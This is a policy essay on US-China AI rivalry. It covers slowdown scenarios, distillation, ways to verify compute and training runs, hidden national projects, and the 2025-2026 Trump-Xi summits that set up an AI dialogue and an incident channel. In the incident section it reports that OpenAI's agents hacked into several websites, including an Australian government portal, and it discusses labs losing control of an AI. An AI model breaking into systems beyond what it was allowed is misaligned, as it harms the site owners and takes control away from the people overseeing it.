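The objection to slowing down is strongest if the slowdown is long and China ignores it. If the United States stopped improving its models for a year while China continued at its usual speed, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month Chinese lead. If AI were by then speeding up its own development, the United States might never catch up. The world would also still be at risk from runaway AI, because a Chinese company could lose control of its AI just as an American one could. Sacks concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the hardest dilemma in his plan.

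But Chinese companies might also slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who is drafting, or riding close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They distil American models, copy proven methods, and can buy the same training data for much less by waiting a few months. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States instead of six or seven.

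On those figures, Chinese companies that could learn nothing more from American ones might need up to 13 months, instead of seven, to reach the level where the Americans stopped. A year's pause would then leave the United States barely ahead. But China could keep learning from existing American models, so the result would probably fall between a small American lead and a five-month Chinese one. Learning from a leader also helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake, because a company that has drawn level has nobody left to copy.

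The kind of slowdown matters too. If American companies kept building models but released them six months later, they would have more time for testing, and Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new models to distil. The American lead in released models would shrink, though the lead might not if unreleased models are counted. Delaying releases would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most.

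Limiting the compute that companies use for research would slow that growth, but it would also shrink the lead. ChinaTalk accepts an estimate that the leading American companies' sixteenfold advantage in compute would by itself put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Cutting compute by half would leave about half of the present lead, and cutting it by three quarters would remove nearly all of it. These figures are quite uncertain. With the threefold yearly gain from software assumed earlier, one halving would set the companies back almost eight months, which is more than the whole lead.

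### When both sides would hold back

A freeze would keep the United States ahead, but China could still gain from one, depending on what it expects to happen otherwise. Freezing the gap at seven months helps China if it expects to fall 14 months behind, and hurts it if it expects to catch up. The opposite is true for the United States, so if both governments have the same forecast, one of them must decide that the extra safety is worth giving up some competitive advantage. A freeze is easiest to agree on when each side is pessimistic about its own chances. It would also leave both countries free to spread the AI they already have, which suits China's emphasis on adoption.

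The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. This outcome disappears if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut. The newspaper therefore faults Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data with Beijing about dangerous incidents. The criticism is fair, though fewer chips would still slow the sprint and give the leader more time to notice it.

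Washington would want to know that nobody in China was training a large model in secret. Beijing would need to see inside American companies, because those companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Public test scores would not be enough. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

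### Ways of checking

Earlier arms control agreements covered activities that each side could monitor. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were much harder to detect. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express objects that satellites cannot measure how fast AI improves itself. An AI treaty would probably have to limit inputs such as chips instead, and Amodei concedes that companies might get around such limits.

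The tools for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement are not ready. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urges the American government to speed up work on technology that would let countries verify agreements without trusting each other. Their full report for IFP also recommends using the official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

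Counting chips is the easiest first step because so few companies make them. Inspectors could compare the manufacturers' sales records with the number of chips each data centre declares, and software could check that the chips stay there. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Nvidia built software of this kind in 2025 but made installing it optional. Such software would not find chips already smuggled into China, and Huawei's chips would need a similar system that China agreed to.

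Inspectors could also visit data centres. The closest thing to this in 2026 was at Anthropic, where outside evaluators began working inside the company. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Letting in a rival's inspectors would be much harder, because they might learn the secrets that keep the company ahead. Inspectors also could not visit sites they did not know about.

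Electricity use can help to find the others. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s need 140 megawatts, and the cooling equipment and substations for a site of that size are visible in satellite pictures, which analysts already use to estimate the size of large data centres. But an aluminium smelter can use several times as much power, so a government could hide a cluster in an industrial area. It is also hard to tell from power use what the chips are doing.

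Finding that out requires checks on the training runs. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to confirm that the declared data and code lead from one copy to the next. Researchers have tried this on small models. The method works less well for AI that does AI research, because much of that work consists of running finished models.

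### A hidden project

Imperfect checks may still be good enough if they catch a cheat before it overtakes. Let G be the follower's lag in months of normal progress. Let h be the speed of its hidden project and v the speed the agreement allows, where normal progress has a speed of 1. As long as h is greater than v, the hidden project needs

G ÷ (h − v) months

to overtake the leader. Take a lag of seven months and a hidden project that moves at half the normal speed because it has few chips. Under a complete freeze, v is 0 and the project needs 14 months. If foreign intelligence has a 10% chance of finding it each month, the chance that it stays hidden that long is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%.

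| Agreement and hidden project | Months to overtake | Chance of staying hidden, 10% monthly risk of discovery | Same, 20% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, project at half speed | 14 | 23% | 4% |
| Slowdown to quarter speed, project at half speed | 28 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Freeze, project at ten times normal speed | 0.7 | 93% | 86% |

The monthly risks of discovery are invented, but the comparison is useful. A slowdown is harder to cheat on than a freeze because the hidden project has to catch up with models that are still improving. In the last row, the project is assumed to have automated its own research. Few inspection systems would catch it in three weeks, so an agreement would have to take effect before either country could automate research in this way. A project that stole the leader's best model would catch up even faster.

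The leader must also discover the project early enough to respond. In the first row's case, a leader that discovered it after ten months could resume work with two months of its lead left.

Monitoring a slowdown would be harder for China than for the United States, because an American project would start out ahead. If that project had a seven-month lead and secretly kept working at half speed while China paused, its lead would double in 14 months. Beijing would therefore need to detect cheating sooner than Washington would, and it has less influence over the supply of chips.

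### What the United States could do alone

Some precautions barely shorten the lead. Outside evaluators take staff time but need not delay training much, and better model security might even lengthen the lead. Fist and colleagues propose that the government define in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Past that point, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into making existing AI more widely used.

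Anthropic has begun to limit how fast it develops AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, but other American companies are still working, so the delay mostly sets Anthropic back relative to them.

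The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. A rule mild enough for the United States to adopt alone might therefore delay progress by less than three months, and a rule that delayed it by a year could use up the whole US lead unless China adopted it too.

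Even a one-year slowdown may be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

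This reasonably answers the charge that a pause means surrender, but it leaves little time for diplomacy. On the earlier estimates, China would catch up with a paused America in about seven to thirteen months. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an international slowdown as an extremely complex kind of arms control. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, so the two governments would need to have most of the inspection methods and treaty terms ready before any pause began.

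## October 2025 to November 2026: AI at the Trump–Xi summits

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their officials had not held a round of talks on AI since Geneva in May 2024. Over the next thirteen months the presidents met three more times, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for emergencies, but they announced no limit on how powerful AI may become or how fast either country may develop it.

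### Busan: minerals and chips

The Busan meeting was about calming a trade war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese promises to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, lift export controls on rare earths and other minerals, end retaliation against American chipmakers and open China's market to American farm goods. None of these promises concerns AI. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

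Before the Busan meeting, Trump told reporters he might discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's best line of AI chips at the time. Afterwards he said that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell, and that China would take the matter up with Nvidia. About six weeks later he approved sales of the older H200. The United States also suspended for a year a new rule extending its export controls to companies at least half owned by restricted ones. The meeting therefore affected how much compute China could get, though neither president presented it as a decision about AI.

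### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and announces that the two countries will build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" means that neither side can gain by striking first, but the presidents used the term much more loosely to describe the whole relationship. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' readouts and concludes that they meant different things by it. Beijing presented it as a doctrine, while Washington promoted the deals.

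Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit, along with those on trade and investment. On 19 May, Beijing confirmed the talks in answer to a reporter's question. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. He spoke of promoting AI as well as governing it, and gave no date, topics or participants.

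This was a small step, since Biden and Xi had already agreed to AI talks in 2023. But it committed the Trump administration, which had campaigned on winning the AI race, to discussing AI's risks with China, its main competitor.

### Washington: two texts and two names

The talks began shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, at a trade meeting in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, after several on trade. China's Commerce Ministry later described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They began a new series, as the two countries had held AI talks in Geneva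 two years earlier under a different arrangement.

Putting AI under the trade talks makes the dialogue less likely to lapse as the Geneva talks did, because He Lifeng and Bessent have direct access to their presidents and meet regularly. But the same officials also bargain over tariffs and minerals, which tempts each side to trade a safety measure for something else. China has wanted relief from chip controls since the first AI talks, and it would be natural for Beijing to ask for it here.

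The dialogue may also lack technical expertise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Brookings warns that this could happen again. A dialogue led by a finance minister and a vice-premier responsible for the economy will need technical staff to avoid it.

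Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before meeting Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and he wanted them to guard together against its misuse.

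The two governments then published nearly identical accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
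| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments reported the same thing, which is solid evidence of an agreement by the test applied to the Biden–Xi meetings. The agreement is modest, because officials can exchange views without deciding anything, and neither government's text requires them to tell the other side about particular models or experiments.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has called for the talks to become part of a wider framework in which more countries have a say.

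### "Super intelligence" is AI

In the American name for the dialogue, "super intelligence" refers to AI in general. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, which in official American usage covers everything from chatbots to targeting software. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout. The name is therefore not evidence that either government has raised superintelligence in the technical sense of machines far more capable than humans.

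The new name also makes superintelligence itself harder to discuss. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could hardly stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, covered both in an article that uses "SI" for AI in general. A reader who took the official term literally would think that Ansari wanted to ban ordinary chatbots, or that Trump and Xi had already reached an agreement on the kind of system Wang warned about. American diplomats will need another word for superintelligence if they ever want to propose limits on it.

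### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has defined an AI incident or named the people who will operate the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

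According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Bessent said before the summit that Washington and Beijing had discussed AI agents that run out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as searching the web or writing and running code. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. If they had hacked into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have blamed the American government.

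The usefulness of the channel depends on whether the country that knows about an incident has a reason to report it. That varies a great deal:

| Incident | Reason to report it | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| One country's AI agent breaks into the other's power grid by accident | To show that it is not an attack | It is embarrassing and shows what the agent can do |
| Criminals use AI to attack banks in both countries | Each country can help the other stop them | A warning may reveal how the country found out |
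| A laboratory loses control of an AI inside its own country | The other country can protect its networks | The rival learns how advanced the AI is, and may sabotage it |
| One country steals the other's model | None for the thief | The theft works best if nobody notices |

Bessent's examples come from the first two rows, where both countries usually gain by talking. The third row matters most for the dangers of superintelligence, but the incentives to talk are much weaker there. A government that reported losing control of a very capable AI might confirm that its country was close to superintelligence. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the proposed standoff in which states sabotage each other's bids for dominance, a rival could treat the warning as a reason to attack. Governments are more likely to report such an accident if they have promised each other in advance to help contain it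 instead of exploiting it.

The information the two sides share matters as much as whether they talk. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside a power grid, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack. Washington has a 90% chance of calling to explain if it is an accident, and a 60% chance of calling to lie if it is an attack. A call would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 30% to about 22%.

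Suppose Washington also sends the agent's logs, and a government hiding an attack would have only a 10% chance of producing convincing fakes. If an accident still has a 90% chance of leading to a call with good logs, Beijing's estimate of the chance that it was attacked falls below 5%. These figures are invented, but the example shows why a phone line is not enough. Each side would also need to know which records the other could provide, and how to check them without learning a frontier model's secrets.

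On the same numbers, having a channel also creates a danger. If Washington does not call, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 30% to 63%, because an attacker would be more likely to stay silent. Without a channel, Beijing could infer much less from silence. Once the channel exists, then, the governments have to be able to use it quickly.

That could be difficult because a company will often discover an accident before its government does. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. In China, operators of critical infrastructure have an hour to report a serious cyber incident. An AI agent can do a lot of damage even in an hour. A useful agreement would need rules for companies as well as for the officials who answer the phone.

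According to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprints Yuyuan Tantian's commentary, the Chinese side wanted to begin on such rules in November. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to include, and what should happen if one side fails to report. This agenda is sensible because the countries would need a shared definition of serious loss of control if they agreed to slow down, and it would be useful even if they never did.

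### The hotline of 1963

Many people have compared the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Americans had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline originally used teleprinters, not telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, and the written messages gave translators time and left a record. Operators sent test messages every hour to make sure the line worked.

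The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off Egypt, President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why. The researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines a similar use for an AI channel, which he calls "a step in the right direction". But he observes that if American agents entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

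The 1963 hotline was simpler to use than an AI hotline would be, for two reasons. Johnson used it to explain aircraft he controlled, whereas a president might know little about a private company's AI agents. Everyone could also recognise an aircraft or a missile, but if ten thousand copies of an AI were attacking computers around the world, the two governments might need days to find out whose copies they were, what they were trying to do and whether anyone could still switch them off.

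A closer precedent is an American–Soviet agreement of 1971. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could risk nuclear war. The two countries already had a hotline, and the agreement specified some occasions when they had to communicate. The AI channel has no published equivalent. The 1971 agreement came eight years after the hotline agreement, and a similar delay may be far too long for a technology whose abilities change every few months.

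A channel also fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have tended to treat such calls as a reward for good relations, whereas Americans want them most when relations are bad. The AI channel could avoid this problem if technical staff used it routinely, for false alarms and small incidents as well as emergencies. Both sides would then have practice before a serious incident, and refusing to talk would interrupt a normal working relationship.

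### Shenzhen: what Bessent reported

The next summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

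The presidents had many other subjects to discuss and only about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump spoke of Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and Chinese purchases from American farmers. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted foreign rentals of AI chips, and China had protested.

In the Chinese account, which Global Times relays from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader in scope than the 2024 Lima commitment, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Control over AI in general could include the ability to correct or stop a system that resists. But Xi did not explain what human control requires, and China's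 government could endorse the phrase without changing how anyone trains a model.

Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview at length, and in it Bessent stated at least two different rules. He began by saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". But in the same sentence he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and later he mentioned only major operations.

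Many warships carry guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow. A rule that covered every decision would forbid this, while a rule about major operations would allow it. The narrower rule might also let a general approve an offensive once and leave AI to choose thousands of targets. Bessent did not say whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

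China may also have understood the conversation differently. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems. The Lima sentence, by contrast, appeared in both governments' readouts. Bessent's account is plausible, because China had called in 2025 for human control of all relevant weapons systems. But without a written text, the two governments could later disagree about what they had promised.

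The armed forces would have to carry out any such promise. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that they discussed how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air, but does not list AI among the subjects. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored.

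Even a written rule might have little effect in a war. Pentagon policy already calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, without requiring a person to approve every shot. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He worries that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to accept or reject each recommendation is formally involved in the decision but has no time to check it. To prevent this, a rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer must have, and both armed forces would lose some of the speed that makes AI attractive to them.

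Trump and Xi also held a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin, and The Straits Times summarised the result as calls for world peace and fewer nuclear weapons. Cuts could be risky if AI made the remaining weapons easier to find, because an attacker is more likely to find every weapon in a smaller arsenal. Deep cuts would therefore make it more important to protect the remaining weapons or to limit the systems used to find them.

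### Has the dialogue met again?

In its September text, China promised another exchange in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two countries had set the session for November 27 and were preparing it through their trade consultations. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. It is not clear whether the session took place or who attended.

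The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the White House might also argue that this fulfilled its promise of an exchange by November. But their meeting lasted an hour and covered many subjects, so it could not have settled which incidents to report or who should answer a warning. If officials did not meet separately, the detailed work that both sides promised in September has barely begun.

The United States and China could start with testing. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has proposed an exchange on this, so it looks like the easiest subject for the dialogue to take up. The two countries could compare tests for whether a model helps people build biological weapons, and neither would have to reveal how it made the model or slow its development. That would reduce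 the danger from terrorists, but it would do less about AI that companies use internally for months before release, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. The main business seems to be trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a truce that expires in January. AI may come up, but Washington has asked the G20 not to govern it, so a broad agreement on AI is unlikely there.

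### How far this governs transformative AI

So far the summits have hardly addressed how to govern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The passages that set up the dialogue and the channel do not mention AGI, self-improving AI or the possibility that one country might use superintelligence to dominate the others. They contain no limit on compute, no right to inspect a laboratory and no condition under which a company must stop. The November 2026 chip rule will probably affect China's progress towards AGI more than anything the presidents announced together.

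This was partly deliberate. Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was, and at Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good", though he said people had to be careful with it. Bessent insists that the military understanding has nothing to do with the competition, and that American laboratories must stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, a shrinking lead could end the willingness to talk just as an agreement became more valuable to both sides.

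The strongest case for the summits is that they reduce the risk of a war by mistake. Much of the danger described earlier comes from what governments believe about each other's AI, and a call backed by good evidence could stop a frightened government from treating an accident as an attack. A channel for such calls would be worth having even if superintelligence were decades away. It might also lead to further agreements, as the 1963 hotline did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. But the first American–Soviet limits on missile launchers took another nine years, even though both governments already knew what they were limiting and how to count it.

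| Summit | Main subjects | American written statement | Chinese written statement | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Tariffs, minerals, fentanyl | Lists no Chinese commitment on AI | AI is a promising field for cooperation | Trump: the presidents discussed chips, but not Blackwell |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trade, investment, "strategic stability" | Fact sheet on deals for workers, farmers and industry | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent: talks on "AI protocols" are a main achievement |
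| Washington, September 2026 | Trade, AI, international security | "SI" dialogue and channel for "SI incidents" | The same, but with "AI" | Bessent: talks before the summit covered runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trade, Iran, Taiwan, AI | Nothing on the military understanding | Guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control | Bessent: humans must take part in major military decisions |
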